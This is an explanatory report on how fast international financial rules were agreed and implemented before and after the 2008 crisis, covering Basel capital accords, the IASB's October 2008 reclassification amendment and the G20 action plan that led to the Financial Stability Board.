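# How fast international financial rules were agreed after the 2008 crisis, and what that implies for AI rules after a visible failure

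## How international financial standards are made, and how long they took before 2008

An international financial standard is a text that national regulators agree in an international committee. It has no legal force in a country until that country puts it into law. Such standards set, for example, how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners and how companies value what they own. After Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, governments and regulators agreed a series of new standards in months, though comparable texts had usually taken years. Many of the new rules then took a decade or more to become national law, and in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the same committees postponed what was still unfinished. The episode is evidence of how quickly countries can write common rules after a visible failure, a question now open for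 artificial intelligence.

### The bodies that write the rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the global minimum standards for banks. According to the Committee's own history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany disturbed currency and banking markets. It has since expanded beyond the G10 to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The Committee decides by consensus and submits its main decisions for approval to the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS), which oversees it. Before the 2008 crisis, the governors and chief supervisors of the G10 countries had this role.

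Securities regulators, who oversee exchanges, brokers and investment funds, work through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private board of experts in London, sets international accounting standards, which the European Union has required listed groups to use since 2005. Accounting standards also affect bank regulation, because banks calculate their capital from their accounts. The IASB can therefore change a bank's measured strength even when the Basel rules stay the same.

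None of these bodies could give orders to the others. In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (the largest rich democracies) created the Financial Stability Forum to bring together finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and standard setters. The Forum coordinated their work and made recommendations, most notably in a report of April 2008. A year later the G20, a wider group that includes the large emerging economies, replaced it with the Financial Stability Board. The G7 and the G20 don't write detailed rules, but they can set tasks for the technical committees below them. A 1996 report by the G7 finance ministers called for effective supervision in all important financial centres, and in September 1997 the Basel Committee published 25 core principles for it. This was quick, but the principles set no ratio for banks to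 meet, and rules with numerical requirements took longer.

### What a capital requirement is

Most of the numbers concern capital. A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from owners' money, which absorbs losses, and not from debt. Set it too low and a bad year can sink the bank and endanger its depositors; set it too high and the bank lends less than it could, as the Basel Committee explained in the notes to *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication* (2004). The Committee's first accord, of 1988, now known as Basel I, put the minimum in this form:

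capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Each asset counted in the denominator at a weight set by its class. A company loan of 100, weighted at 100%, needed 8 of capital, and a home mortgage of 100, weighted at 50%, needed 4. Because weights below 100% shrank the denominator, a bank could meet the 8% requirement with owners' money well below 8% of its total funding. The weights applied to whole classes, so a loan to a sound company needed as much capital as a loan of the same size to a shaky one.

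The 1988 accord dealt with the risk that borrowers fail to pay. Banks also have a trading book, made up of positions they hold to trade or to hedge trades rather than loans they mean to keep. It can lose money overnight when market prices move, even if every borrower keeps paying, so it needs a separate calculation.

### From a problem to a supervised rule

Work on a standard begins when a crisis exposes a problem or when supervisors find that an existing rule no longer fits what banks do. Basel II replaced the 1988 accord for the second reason, because the accord's broad classes had become a poor measure of risk. Once the problem is identified, the Committee publishes a consultative document, a draft standard on which anyone may comment before the final text. The Charter of the Basel Committee (2018) makes this step compulsory for standards and normally allows 90 days for comment, though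 the period may exceptionally be shorter or longer. The Charter dates only from 2013, but the Committee had already asked for comments on its draft of the first accord in December 1987.

Consultation gives supervisors knowledge they lack, and it also gives a say to those who will bear the cost of the rules. The central banks of Brazil and Burundi, the International Air Transport Association, Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers were among those who commented on the third draft of Basel II, published as *Basel II* (2003). The Committee's *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001) shows the effect of such comments. After more than 250 responses to the second draft, the Committee announced that it would cut the share of capital set aside for operational risk (losses from failed systems, processes or staff). It also expected to lower the basic calibration for banks that used their own credit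 ratings and to require less capital for loans to small firms. All of these changes favoured the banks, but they do not necessarily mean that the banks had captured the Committee. It had said from the start that it wanted to keep capital for the average bank where it was, and its evidence suggested that the draft would require more.

The data needed to find that out come from the next step, a quantitative impact study, in which banks apply the draft rules to their own portfolios and report how much their required capital would change. More than 350 banks in 43 countries took part in the Basel Committee's third study for Basel II, with results in May 2003. The Committee needed those figures to estimate how to hold the overall level of capital steady. In the final text, *Basel II* (2004), it estimated that it would have to multiply the requirements calculated from banks' own ratings by 1.06.

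A second draft usually follows, and sometimes a third, before the final text goes to the governors for endorsement. Each country then has to put the rule into effect through its own legislative or rule-making procedure. This often includes another round of comments and another impact assessment, so the industry can argue the same points again. Finally, supervisors check banks' calculations and, where a rule lets a bank use its own models, decide whether those models are good enough.

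Countries follow these non-binding texts largely because the officials who agree them also write or enforce the rules at home. A common minimum also stops foreign rivals with less capital from undercutting a country's own banks. Once enough countries apply it, markets treat it as a test of whether a bank is sound. More than 100 countries, most of them without a seat on the Committee, eventually adopted the 1988 accord in some form.

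### The pace before 2008

The Committee discussed bank capital from the beginning. Goodhart (2011) recounts in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* that the first papers circulated to members dealt with the rules protecting banks' solvency and liquidity. The papers showed that these rules differed widely between countries. Continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios, while the Anglo-Saxon countries had no formal ratio. Germany let banks count no subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind other creditors) as capital, Denmark allowed up to 40% and Luxembourg up to 50%. The members described these differences but did not try to settle them. Goodhart's account draws on the Committee's archives and interviews with many of the participants.

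The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s moved the members to act because it made them fear that the largest banks' capital was shrinking as risks grew. They also worried about banks competing under unequal national rules. The draft of December 1987 became a final accord in July 1988, only seven months later, but a long argument had preceded the draft. The accord came roughly six years after Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not service its debts. Banks then had until the end of 1992 to meet the 8% capital requirement, and in September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the G10's internationally active banks met it.

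The first rules for trading risks took longer to draft. The Committee released its proposals in early 1993, according to *The Supervisory Treatment of Banks' Market Risk* (1994), a paper from Australia's central bank. It issued a second package for comment in April 1995, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). It issued the final amendment in January 1996, which was to take effect at the end of 1997. The amendment allowed banks for the first time to calculate a capital requirement with their own value-at-risk models, which estimate the loss a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a set probability.

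Basel II took even longer, and the Committee repeatedly delayed it. It published its first proposal in June 1999. In the second draft, *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), it promised a final text by the end of that year and a start in 2004. Five months later it moved the final text to 2002 and the start to 2005. In December 2001, in *Progress towards completion of the new Basel Capital Accord* (2001), it added another review, which it said it did not expect to be lengthy, and gave no new schedule. The third draft came in April 2003. Even then, John Hawke, the head of the American agency that supervises national banks, called the impact study's results "not reliable" and wanted another study, according to Institutional Investor's *Basel under threat*. The final text appeared in June 2004, two and a half years after the first deadline.

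| Standard | First draft | Final text | Draft to final text | Promised start | Final text to promised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months | End of 1992 | About 4½ years |
| Market-risk amendment | Early 1993 | January 1996 | Nearly 3 years | End of 1997 | About 2 years |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | 5 years | End of 2006; end of 2007 for the most advanced methods | 2½ to 3½ years |

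Countries applied Basel II unevenly. Many banks around the world moved to it in about 2007, according to the textbook chapter *Basel I, Basel II, and Solvency II*. In the United States, the Federal Reserve did not approve a rule for the largest banks until November 2007 (*Board approves final rules to implement Basel II risk-based capital framework*, 2007), and the rule took effect on 1 April 2008 (Federal Register, *Risk-Based Capital Standards*, 2007). Before the new requirements applied in full, a bank had to calculate its capital under both the old and the new rules for four consecutive quarters to its supervisor's satisfaction. It then had to pass through three transition periods of at least a year each, during which the cumulative fall in its requirement could not exceed 5%, then 10%, then 15%. American regulators were still giving large banks permission to begin using the advanced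 methods in February 2014 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework*, 2014), nearly ten years after the agreement in Basel and well after the Committee had published Basel III.

### Four dates, and where the clock starts

Four dates are enough to compare such different cases: the triggering event, the final international text, the start date set in that text, and the date the rules took effect in national law. Agreement time runs from the triggering event to the final text, and implementation time runs from the final text to the date the rules took effect. The start date set in the text divides implementation time into the time negotiators allowed and the time countries took beyond that.

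The American version of Basel II shows how the date of entry into force can mislead. The Committee had promised implementation of the most advanced methods by the end of 2007, and the American rule entered into force on 1 April 2008. Measured by that date, implementation took three years and nine months and ran only three months late. But a rule can be law for years before it determines how much capital any bank must hold. When the gap is that long, the record should also include the date banks began using the rule. Each country has its own date of entry into force, so an implementation time is always specific to a jurisdiction.

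The triggering event is harder to date, because the 2008 crisis was already under way in 2007. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Banks grew wary of lending to one another, and the European Central Bank lent them about €95 billion that day. In September depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, which the British government nationalised the following February. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it with financing from the Federal Reserve. The American government took control of the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 7 September 2008. On 15 September it let Lehman Brothers file for bankruptcy, and the next day the Federal Reserve offered the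 insurer AIG a loan of up to $85 billion to keep it from going bankrupt too.

Counting from the BNP Paribas announcement instead of Lehman's bankruptcy adds thirteen months to every agreement time. That is a small share of the total for a standard that took eight years, but more than half of it for the fast ones. The trading-book package that the Committee completed on 13 July 2009 took ten months from Lehman and twenty-three from August 2007. The chronology in the Committee's *Basel II* pages shows that it had published drafts for part of that package on 22 July 2008, with comments due by 15 October, so Lehman failed in the middle of the comment period. The Committee also issued its principles for managing liquidity risk in September 2008, so their agreement time measured from Lehman is close to zero, which is absurd as a measure of how fast anyone worked.

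There is still a good argument for counting from the later date, 15 September 2008, when Lehman failed. Supervisors had been working on the weaknesses of the rules since well before then, but heads of government had not taken charge. The leaders of the G20 first met as a group two months after the failure. For the crisis cases, 15 September is the better start for measuring how fast rules follow a failure that nobody can overlook. It also makes the standard setters look quickest, and an agreement time counted from it means little without a note of which drafts already existed that day.

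## The accounting change of October 2008, made without consultation

When Lehman Brothers failed, the IASB had no draft of a rule that would let banks stop valuing trading assets at market prices. It issued the final rule 28 days later, on 13 October 2008, and by 17 October the rule was law throughout the European Union. The board skipped its usual consultation to move this quickly. The change relaxed an existing rule, and the banks welcomed it.

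### What the amendment changed

IAS 39, the international standard for measuring financial instruments, allowed two main ways of valuing a bond. Under fair value, a bank reported the price it could sell the bond for that day, or a model's estimate of that price if nobody was trading. Under amortised cost, it reported what it had paid, gradually adjusted towards the amount the issuer would repay. A fall in the market price was not enough by itself for the bank to record a loss under amortised cost. The bank needed objective evidence of a specific event, such as a default or a severe downgrade, and that evidence usually came well after the price had fallen.

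The accounting method depended on how the bank had classified the bond. Banks recorded trading assets at fair value and included every change in price in profit. They also recorded assets "available for sale" at fair value, but took the price changes directly to equity. They recorded loans, and bonds they meant to hold to maturity, at amortised cost. Before October 2008 a bank could not move an asset out of the trading category.

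The amendment allowed banks to reclassify financial assets other than derivatives. For securities, it required "rare" circumstances, but the IASB (2008) said in its press release that the market turmoil of the third quarter was a possible example, so the condition restrained hardly anyone. Banks could also backdate the change to 1 July.

A hypothetical bank has €25 million of owners' equity. On 1 July 2008 its trading category holds bonds that cost €100 million and still have that market value. In the autumn buyers disappear, and the bonds' market value falls to €85 million on 1 November and €80 million on 31 December, though the issuers keep paying. The example assumes that the rest of the bank breaks even and ignores interest and tax.

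| Treatment (€ million) | Bonds in the accounts, 31 December | Loss reported since 1 July | Equity, 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value throughout | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Moved to amortised cost in late October, dated back to 1 July | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Moved to amortised cost on 1 November | 85 | 15 | 10 |

The bank in the second row already knows the price has fallen when it makes its choice. The value on 1 July becomes the bonds' new cost, and the loss disappears from the accounts. A bank that waited until November could not backdate the move, so it kept the loss up to the day it moved the bonds. The bonds are the same in all three rows. If the issuers repay in full, the bank in the first row books the 20 as gains later. If they default, the other two banks take their losses then. A careful reader could still find the fair values in the notes, because the board also amended IFRS 7, the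 companion standard on disclosure, to make banks report what they had moved and what it was worth.

### Ten days in October

European governments demanded the change. On 7 October the EU's finance ministers agreed that European banks should get the same treatment as their American competitors for the third quarter, according to a news story reposted as *Gun to the Head of the International Accounting Standards Board?* (2008). That quarter had ended a week earlier, which is why the change was backdated. American rules let a bank move assets out of trading in rare circumstances, so the complaint had a basis, but it omitted the tougher American rules for writing down an asset once a bank had moved it.

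Sir David Tweedie, then chairman of the IASB, described the European Commission's pressure on the board to British members of parliament on 11 November, in evidence printed in the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2008). The Commission could delete words from an international standard before making it EU law, but it could not add any. The responsible commissioner had said in a speech that he had legislation ready to delete the restriction on moving assets out of the trading category. Banks could then have moved assets at their original purchase price without having to tell anyone. Tweedie called this "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". He also expected the United States to give up its plan to adopt international standards if Europe departed from them again.

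Stephen Haddrill, who headed the association of British insurers, told the same committee that the Commission was itself under pressure from the French government. Banks had lobbied too, and the Institute of International Finance, an association of large banks, played a leading role.

In the week before 13 October, the trustees who oversee the IASB agreed to suspend its due process, which normally gives the public at least three months to comment. The board discussed an eight-day comment period but dropped that too. It did ask the American standard setter, the American securities regulator and the large audit firms whether its text matched the American rule. IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008) records that a committee of the EU's member states approved the amendment unanimously on 15 October. The Commission adopted it the same day. The European Commission's regulation (2008)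 took effect on 17 October and applied directly in every member state, so no national parliament had to act.

Tweedie told the committee that he had considered resigning. People in the United States had asked him whether the IASB was now a European body, and countries that put each standard before their own legislature had received this one without warning. The board had also made a mistake in the transition rules, of which he said, "That is what happens when you do not consult." A correction on 27 November made clear that banks could not backdate any reclassification made on or after 1 November (IAS Plus, *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments*, 2008).

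By then the Commission had requested three further changes in time for the year-end accounts, in a letter of 27 October, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). One would have let banks reclassify assets they had chosen to carry at fair value. American rules did not permit this either, so the argument about equal treatment now worked against the Commission. Tweedie said the board would hold public round tables, follow due process and perhaps change nothing.

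### Which banks used it, and what they gained

Fiechter (2011), in *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, examined the 2008 accounts of 219 European banks and found that about a third had made extensive use of the option. On average these banks moved assets worth 3.9% of their balance sheets. This was 131% of their book equity, so a modest fall in the price of those assets would have cost them a good part of that equity. Their mean return on equity went from −1.4% to +1.3%. Use was more common among the largest firms. IAS Plus' *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments* (2009) records that European securities regulators found 61 of 100 large financial companies had reclassified assets. The audit firm Mazars, in *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, found that eleven out of twelve banks had done so, together avoiding €13.5 billion of losses.

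The effect on regulatory capital was smaller, and very uneven. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2023), in *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, studied 302 listed banks in 39 countries. Of these, 124 used the option in financial year 2008, and 82 of those raised their tier 1 capital (the highest-quality kind) by a total of €19.1 billion as a result. In the same year, the banks in the sample received €107.8 billion from government support and €29.7 billion from share issues and similar transactions. The median gain among the 82 was only 0.09% of risk-weighted assets, but the top 5% gained more than 1.3%, at a time when most countries required tier 1 capital of 4%.

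Banks short of capital were the most likely to reclassify assets. All else equal, a bank with an above-median capital buffer was about 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Weak banks also have weak profits to hide, so this alone does not prove that capital was the motive. Bischof and colleagues therefore compared banks under different national rules. Some supervisors left unrealised price changes on available-for-sale assets out of their capital calculations, so moving those assets did little or nothing for a bank's capital there. Among banks that used the option, those under such rules were 17 to 26 percentage points less likely to move available-for-sale assets, depending on the sample. This is fairly good evidence that capital mattered, but it was not the only motive, since 42 of the 124 banks saved no capital.

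The banks that saved capital in this way did badly afterwards. In the adverse scenario of the 2011 European stress test, their average tier 1 ratio for 2012 was 6.7%, against 8.3% for the other banks in the sample. By July 2012 their shares had roughly halved since September 2008, while those of the others had lost about a fifth. The study rightly makes no causal claim from these figures, because the banks that chose the option were already in trouble. The figures do suggest that many of the losses reflected more than a passing panic. At some banks the gap between book value and market value lasted for years. The CFA Institute (2013) calculated that Alpha Bank and the National Bank of Greece would have had to write down their reclassified assets by 62% and 52%, and that Commerzbank avoided a loss worth 17% of its equity in 2011 alone.

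### The defence and the criticism

Banks argued that fair value had stopped measuring anything useful. Russell Picot of the British Bankers' Association told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that banks were marking assets down on the basis of very few transactions, or none. Write-downs also led to further write-downs, because they reduced a bank's capital and pushed it to sell assets, and its sales lowered the price at which other banks had to value the same assets.

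Tweedie accepted that this spiral was a serious problem, but he blamed it on the link between accounts and capital rules. Supervisors could break that link by calculating capital from different numbers, and investors would still see the market values. This seems the better remedy, although supervisors would have had to agree on it in the same few weeks.

Investors mostly disliked the change. Charles Cronin of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, told the committee that prices were falling because borrowers behind the securities had stopped paying. In a poll of the institute's members, 79% opposed relaxing the rules. One British fund manager wrote that investors were avoiding bank shares because they did not believe the accounts showed the full losses. Share prices are weak evidence for this view. When the IASB announced the amendment, shares of banks that later used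 it to save capital fell about 0.9% relative to their national markets, a result that Bischof and colleagues found barely statistically significant. Only 42 of the 124 reclassifying banks published everything that IFRS 7 required. Shares in the others became more expensive to trade, a sign that investors knew less about those banks.

Frozen markets are a reason to stop relying on market prices from now on, but a poor reason to let a bank look back over four months and choose the date that suits it. In 2009, when banks could no longer backdate, only eight in the sample gained capital from the option, about €0.5 billion in all. Hindsight was clearly a large part of the option's appeal, though the end of backdating may not explain the whole drop, because markets also recovered that year.

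Tweedie defended the decision to skip consultation by arguing that the alternative was worse. If the Commission had deleted the restriction itself, banks could have moved assets at old prices without disclosure. Paul Boyle, the head of Britain's accounting regulator, agreed. Nobody can test this, because the Commission never had to carry out its threat, but the disclosure rules that later let researchers measure the effect exist because the IASB wrote the text. Critics replied that a standard setter that gives way once invites the next demand, and the Commission's letter arrived two weeks later.

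### The replacement took until 2018

Meanwhile, the board had to replace the whole of IAS 39, which the G20 was also pressing it to do. The commissioner, Charlie McCreevy, complained that ministers found the board's approach "over-academic", The Accountant reported in *IFRS users could have a new financial instruments classification*. At the same conference John Smith, a board member, promised a draft within six months but insisted on due process. More than 200 individuals and organisations commented on the proposals (Hamilton, 2009, *IASB Chair Charts Path to New Fair Value Standard*). The IASB published the first part of the new standard, IFRS 9, in November 2009 and planned for companies to apply it from January 2013, but it did not finish the standard until July 2014.

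| | Triggering event | Final text | Start date set in the text | In use in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification amendment | 15 September 2008 | 13 October 2008 | 1 July 2008 | 17 October 2008 |
| IFRS 9 | 15 September 2008 | July 2014 | January 2018 | January 2018 |

Under IFRS 9, an asset's category depends on how the bank manages it and what payments the asset promises. A bank may move assets between categories only when it changes how it manages them, and it may never backdate the move. The standard also requires banks to book expected losses before any default. Supervisors urged banks to apply this requirement flexibly during the pandemic in 2020.

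The amendment was much smaller than IFRS 9. It changed a few paragraphs and borrowed its central idea from an existing American rule. Tweedie said that matching the American rules in full would have taken pages and pages, so the board did the minimum. IFRS 9 had to set out how every bank would value its assets and provide for bad loans.

The October 2008 amendment was optional, so it did not force any bank to raise capital or build a new system, and the banks that stood to gain had asked for it. The investors who objected had no vote in the European committee. An existing body can evidently write a rule in days when the text is short and loosens an existing rule. The correction of November 2008 was even shorter, but it restricted what banks could do. The European Commission (2009) endorsed it on 9 September 2009, more than nine months after the IASB issued it, whereas it had endorsed the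 original amendment within two days.

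## The G20 action plan of November 2008 and the creation of the Financial Stability Board

On 15 November 2008, 61 days after Lehman Brothers failed, G20 leaders met in Washington and agreed on 47 tasks for their finance ministers and regulators. They set a deadline of 31 March 2009 for 28 of the tasks and left the other 19 for the medium term. In March, the finance ministers announced that those 28 were complete. Most of the 28 continued work that regulators had begun before Lehman failed, and many required only a draft, a review or a recommendation.

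### A list with a deadline

The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) consists of a statement of principles and an action plan. The plan groups the tasks under five headings, from transparency to reform of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The leaders made their finance ministers responsible for the whole list and promised to meet again by 30 April 2009 to review it. The G20 could not order the Basel Committee or the IASB to act, but officials from its richer members already sat on most of the committees that would do the work, and the next summit gave them a reason to produce results by then.

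The plan's wording made the 31 March deadline easier to meet. The Basel Committee was to "study the need for" new stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a bad scenario. Accounting bodies were to "significantly advance their work" on the vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets. Standard setters were to "set out" stronger capital requirements for complex credit products, which required only a consultative document. The medium-term list contained much of the harder work, such as a common definition of capital, a single global accounting standard and a review of bankruptcy laws so that a bank operating in many countries could close in an orderly way. The leaders seem to have sorted the tasks by how soon someone could report progress on them.

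The G20 leaders also said they would try to agree by the end of 2008 on the outline of a deal in the Doha round, the world trade talks that had begun in 2001. They did not reach one by then. A summit deadline could hurry officials who already largely agreed, but it did little when governments were still arguing over what each would give up.

### What the Forum had drafted before Lehman failed

In October 2007, two months after credit markets seized up, the G7 asked the Financial Stability Forum to explain what had gone wrong and recommend fixes. A working group led by Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, took six months. In its report of 7 April 2008, the Financial Stability Forum (2008) made 67 recommendations, each with an addressee and a date, and wanted 22 of them finished within the year. The G20 leaders therefore had a precedent for their dated task list, and they took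 a good deal of its content from the report.

About 20 of the 28 immediate actions continue one of the Forum's recommendations, though two of them (on credit derivatives and banks' own risk models) do so only in part.

| Subject | Forum, April 2008 | G20 leaders, November 2008, for 31 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of supervisors for international banks | One for each of the largest global institutions by the end of 2008 | One for every major cross-border institution |
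| Liquidity | Basel Committee to publish draft guidance by July 2008 | Regulators to ensure that firms manage liquidity risk better |
| Credit rating agencies | IOSCO to revise its code of conduct by mid-2008, agencies to adopt it | Regulators to ensure that agencies meet IOSCO's standards, IOSCO to review adoption |
| Off-balance-sheet vehicles | IASB to improve its standards in 2008–09 | Accounting standard setters to advance their work |
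| Complex credit products | Basel Committee to propose higher capital requirements in 2008 | Standard setters to set out higher capital requirements |
| Pay in finance | Regulators to work with firms on the risks, from 2008 | Voluntary or regulatory action against pay that rewards excessive short-term returns |

The leaders set a later date for the groups of supervisors than the Forum had, though for a somewhat wider set of firms. Other work was already finished or well advanced, including the Basel Committee's liquidity principles and its drafts of tougher trading-book rules, which later became part of the July 2009 revisions. In their declaration, the leaders called IOSCO's code "agreed and strengthened".

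Eight of the immediate actions were new. Four dealt with the IMF, the development banks and the supply of credit to poorer countries. The other four concerned the governance of the IASB, a common code for hedge funds, rules against market manipulation, and the admission of emerging economies to the Forum. The leaders also went further than the Forum on credit derivatives. The Forum had dealt mainly with paperwork and settlement, while the leaders wanted more public information and trading on exchanges or electronic platforms.

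People who followed the reform work knew how far it had come. Two months before Lehman failed, *The FSF's Agenda for Financial Reform* (Cornford, 2008) called the Financial Stability Forum's report the most complete multilateral statement of the reform agenda from countries with major financial centres. The Forum's *Follow-up Report on the Implementation of the FSF's April Recommendations* (2008), issued five weeks before the Washington summit, promised to speed up the work where needed and to involve authorities from other large economies. The Forum later wrote that its work had "helped support key aspects" of the action plan, and a comparison of its recommendations with the plan supports this.

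Nobody can say how much of the list regulators would have finished without the summit. Some of the groups of supervisors had still not been set up when the Forum's own deadline passed, so pressure from heads of government probably sped up the work, though the programme already existed.

### Four tasks through three progress reports

The G20 finance ministers met in Horsham, in southern England, on 14 March 2009 and declared in their communiqué that they had "completed the immediate steps in the Washington Action Plan". The British government, which chaired the G20 that year, supported this with a table of results, the G20's *Progress Report on the Immediate Actions of the Washington Action Plan*. It published a second report, the G20's *Progress Report on the Actions of the Washington Action Plan* (2009), on 2 April, the day of the London summit. A third, the G20's *Progress Report on the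 Economic and Financial Actions* (2009), followed on 7 November. By then the leaders had met three times, and the list of commitments had grown to 93 and now included budgets, lending and climate finance.

Supervisory colleges came closest to completion. A college brings together the supervisors of one international bank from the countries where it operates to compare what they know. In March the British chair reported that a majority of the most important firms on the Financial Stability Forum's list had colleges. An update by the Forum (2009) added that many had met in person by the end of 2008. The leaders then gave supervisors until June 2009 to set up the rest, and by November more than thirty large institutions had a college. The Basel Committee was still writing principles for running colleges and planned to finish them in early 2010. The number of colleges does not show how much information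 their members shared.

Credit rating agencies, which grade the riskiness of bonds, had given high grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the leaders wanted them to grade complex products differently from ordinary bonds. In March the chair reported that all the major agencies had adopted codes of conduct based on IOSCO's. But according to the G20 table of 2 April, the large agencies had only largely adopted the changes, or had explained why they had not adopted some of them, such as a separate rating scale for complex products. An agency could therefore reject one of the leaders' specific demands and still count as following the code.

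Registering rating agencies by law, a medium-term action, took longer. The leaders agreed in London that agencies should register by the end of 2009 if regulators relied on their ratings. That November, the G20 chair reported only that national and regional work was "ongoing". The European Union, the United States and Japan had each written new rules by then and were holding talks to remove conflicts between those rules.

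The accounting task concerned the separate entities that banks had set up to hold mortgage securities and other assets. A bank could keep such an entity out of its accounts, but when investors stopped lending to the entity, the bank often had to take the assets back. The IASB published its proposals in December 2008 and accepted comments until 20 March 2009. In London the leaders asked for improved standards by the end of 2009. In November 2009 the IASB still planned to meet that date for its rule on which entities belong in a bank's accounts, but it did not expect its companion rule, on when a bank may remove an asset from its accounts, before the second half of 2010. The American standard setter had finished both of its rules in June 2009, to apply from 2010. A year after the Washington summit, the IASB had no final text. It had relaxed its reclassification rule in 28 days, but now it was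 tightening rules and consulting on them.

In Washington the leaders asked industry bodies for hedge funds, private investment pools that often borrow heavily, to merge their codes of good practice into one. The industry missed the deadline, and in March it promised a common text by the end of April. In London the leaders went further and agreed that hedge funds or their managers would have to register and disclose their borrowing to supervisors. They promised measures by the end of 2009. IOSCO published six principles for regulating the funds in June, and in November the chair reported that legislation was advancing in the major jurisdictions. The leaders had gone from requesting a voluntary code to committing to compulsory registration in less than five months, but a year after Washington, countries were still putting that commitment into law.

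Two of these tasks, setting up colleges for all major cross-border institutions and proposing a hedge-fund code, were unfinished on 14 March even by the plan's own wording. The ministers' claim was therefore too strong, though it holds for many of the tasks that required only a draft or a review. *All talk little action* (2009), a comment on the meeting by the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, dismissed the agreements as "neither original nor complete". That is a fair judgement of the regulatory part, but it is odd to expect originality from a plan with a deadline of four and a half months.

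The leaders had asked firms to reassess their risk models and report to supervisors. Twenty large institutions compared their practices with official and industry recommendations, and a group of senior supervisors published the results in October 2009, though the Forum had expected them in the spring. The firms reported that they fully or partly complied with most of the recommendations, but the supervisors found this too positive overall and concluded that closing the gaps would take considerable spending on information technology. The G20's tables warrant similar caution because they also came from one of its own governments.

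### From Forum to Board

At the London summit on 2 April 2009, 199 days after Lehman failed, the leaders replaced the Forum with the Financial Stability Board. The Board held its first meeting in late June. The leaders endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh, and it took effect on 25 September, 375 days after Lehman failed.

The most visible change was in membership, which expanded before the Forum was renamed the Financial Stability Board. In April 2008 the Forum's national authorities came from 12 jurisdictions, all rich. By mid-March 2009 it had admitted the remaining 11 G20 countries, among them China, India and Brazil, as well as Spain and the European Commission, bringing the number of jurisdictions to 24. Under the Board's charter, a member's number of seats depends on the size of its economy and financial markets and on how it organises supervision. The charter lists three authorities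 each for Brazil, China, India and Russia, as many as for the United States, but only one each for Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Basel Committee expanded at the same time, adding seven countries, including China, India and Brazil.

The Board also received a broader mandate. It was to look for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate the authorities that could correct them and, with the IMF, conduct regular exercises to warn of coming trouble. In April 2008 the Forum had promised only to "encourage" joint reviews of the standard setters' work. Under the charter the Board carries out such reviews itself, to make sure the work is timely and leaves no gaps. The standard setters must report to the Board, though they keep their independence.

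Members also committed to implementing international financial standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews. In a peer review, the other members examine how well one country follows the standards, or compare all members on a single subject. They draw partly on assessments by the IMF and the World Bank. The Board planned to start country reviews before the end of 2009. Reviewers could then at least question a country that applied a standard as late as the United States had applied Basel II.

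The Financial Stability Board could not compel its members to act, because under Article 16 its charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Its main decision-making body, the Plenary, works by consensus, so a single member can hold up a decision. The charter provides for public reporting on members' commitments but sets no penalty for breaking them. The secretariat sits at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and may borrow staff from members. The Board's predecessor worked on a small scale, and the April 2008 report names only seven people under the working group's secretariat. In 2013 the Board became an association under Swiss law, which made it a legal person but gave it no power over its members' laws.

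### Pay as the first test

Bankers' pay was an early test of the new arrangement. Many bankers had received bonuses for a year's profits on deals that later lost money. In April 2008 the Forum had only recommended that regulators work with firms on the risks of such bonuses, and Cornford described the financial industry that summer as trying to defend its control over pay. After Lehman failed, governments had to rescue many financial firms, which left the industry in a poor position to object.

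In April 2009 the Forum published its Principles for Sound Compensation Practices, which the leaders endorsed in London. The principles applied to significant financial institutions, and the Forum expected national supervisors to enforce them. The GHOS later described their aim as aligning pay with "prudent risk-taking and long-term, sustainable performance". Supervisors were to be able to respond if a firm did not adopt sound pay policies, for example by raising its capital requirement. They were also to have the power to change pay arrangements at firms that failed or needed extraordinary public help.

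The Basel Committee added the pay principles to its guidance for supervisors in July and expected banks and supervisors to start using it immediately. In September the Financial Stability Board issued standards for implementing the principles. The G20 leaders endorsed the standards in Pittsburgh, where they also promised central clearing of standard derivatives by the end of 2012. They called on firms to apply the pay standards at once and asked the Board to monitor the results and propose any further measures by March 2010. In October the Basel Committee set up a network of supervisors to compare experience and drew up a method for judging firms' pay practices.

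Agreement therefore took a little over six months for the principles and just over a year for the implementation standards. It is harder to say how long implementation took. It was supposed to start immediately, but the G20 chair reported in November only that "a number of countries have taken or announced action", which does not separate rules already in force from announcements. The Board responded by making pay the subject of its first thematic peer review, which it planned to complete by March 2010. Without the review, members might have continued for a long time to announce action without taking it.

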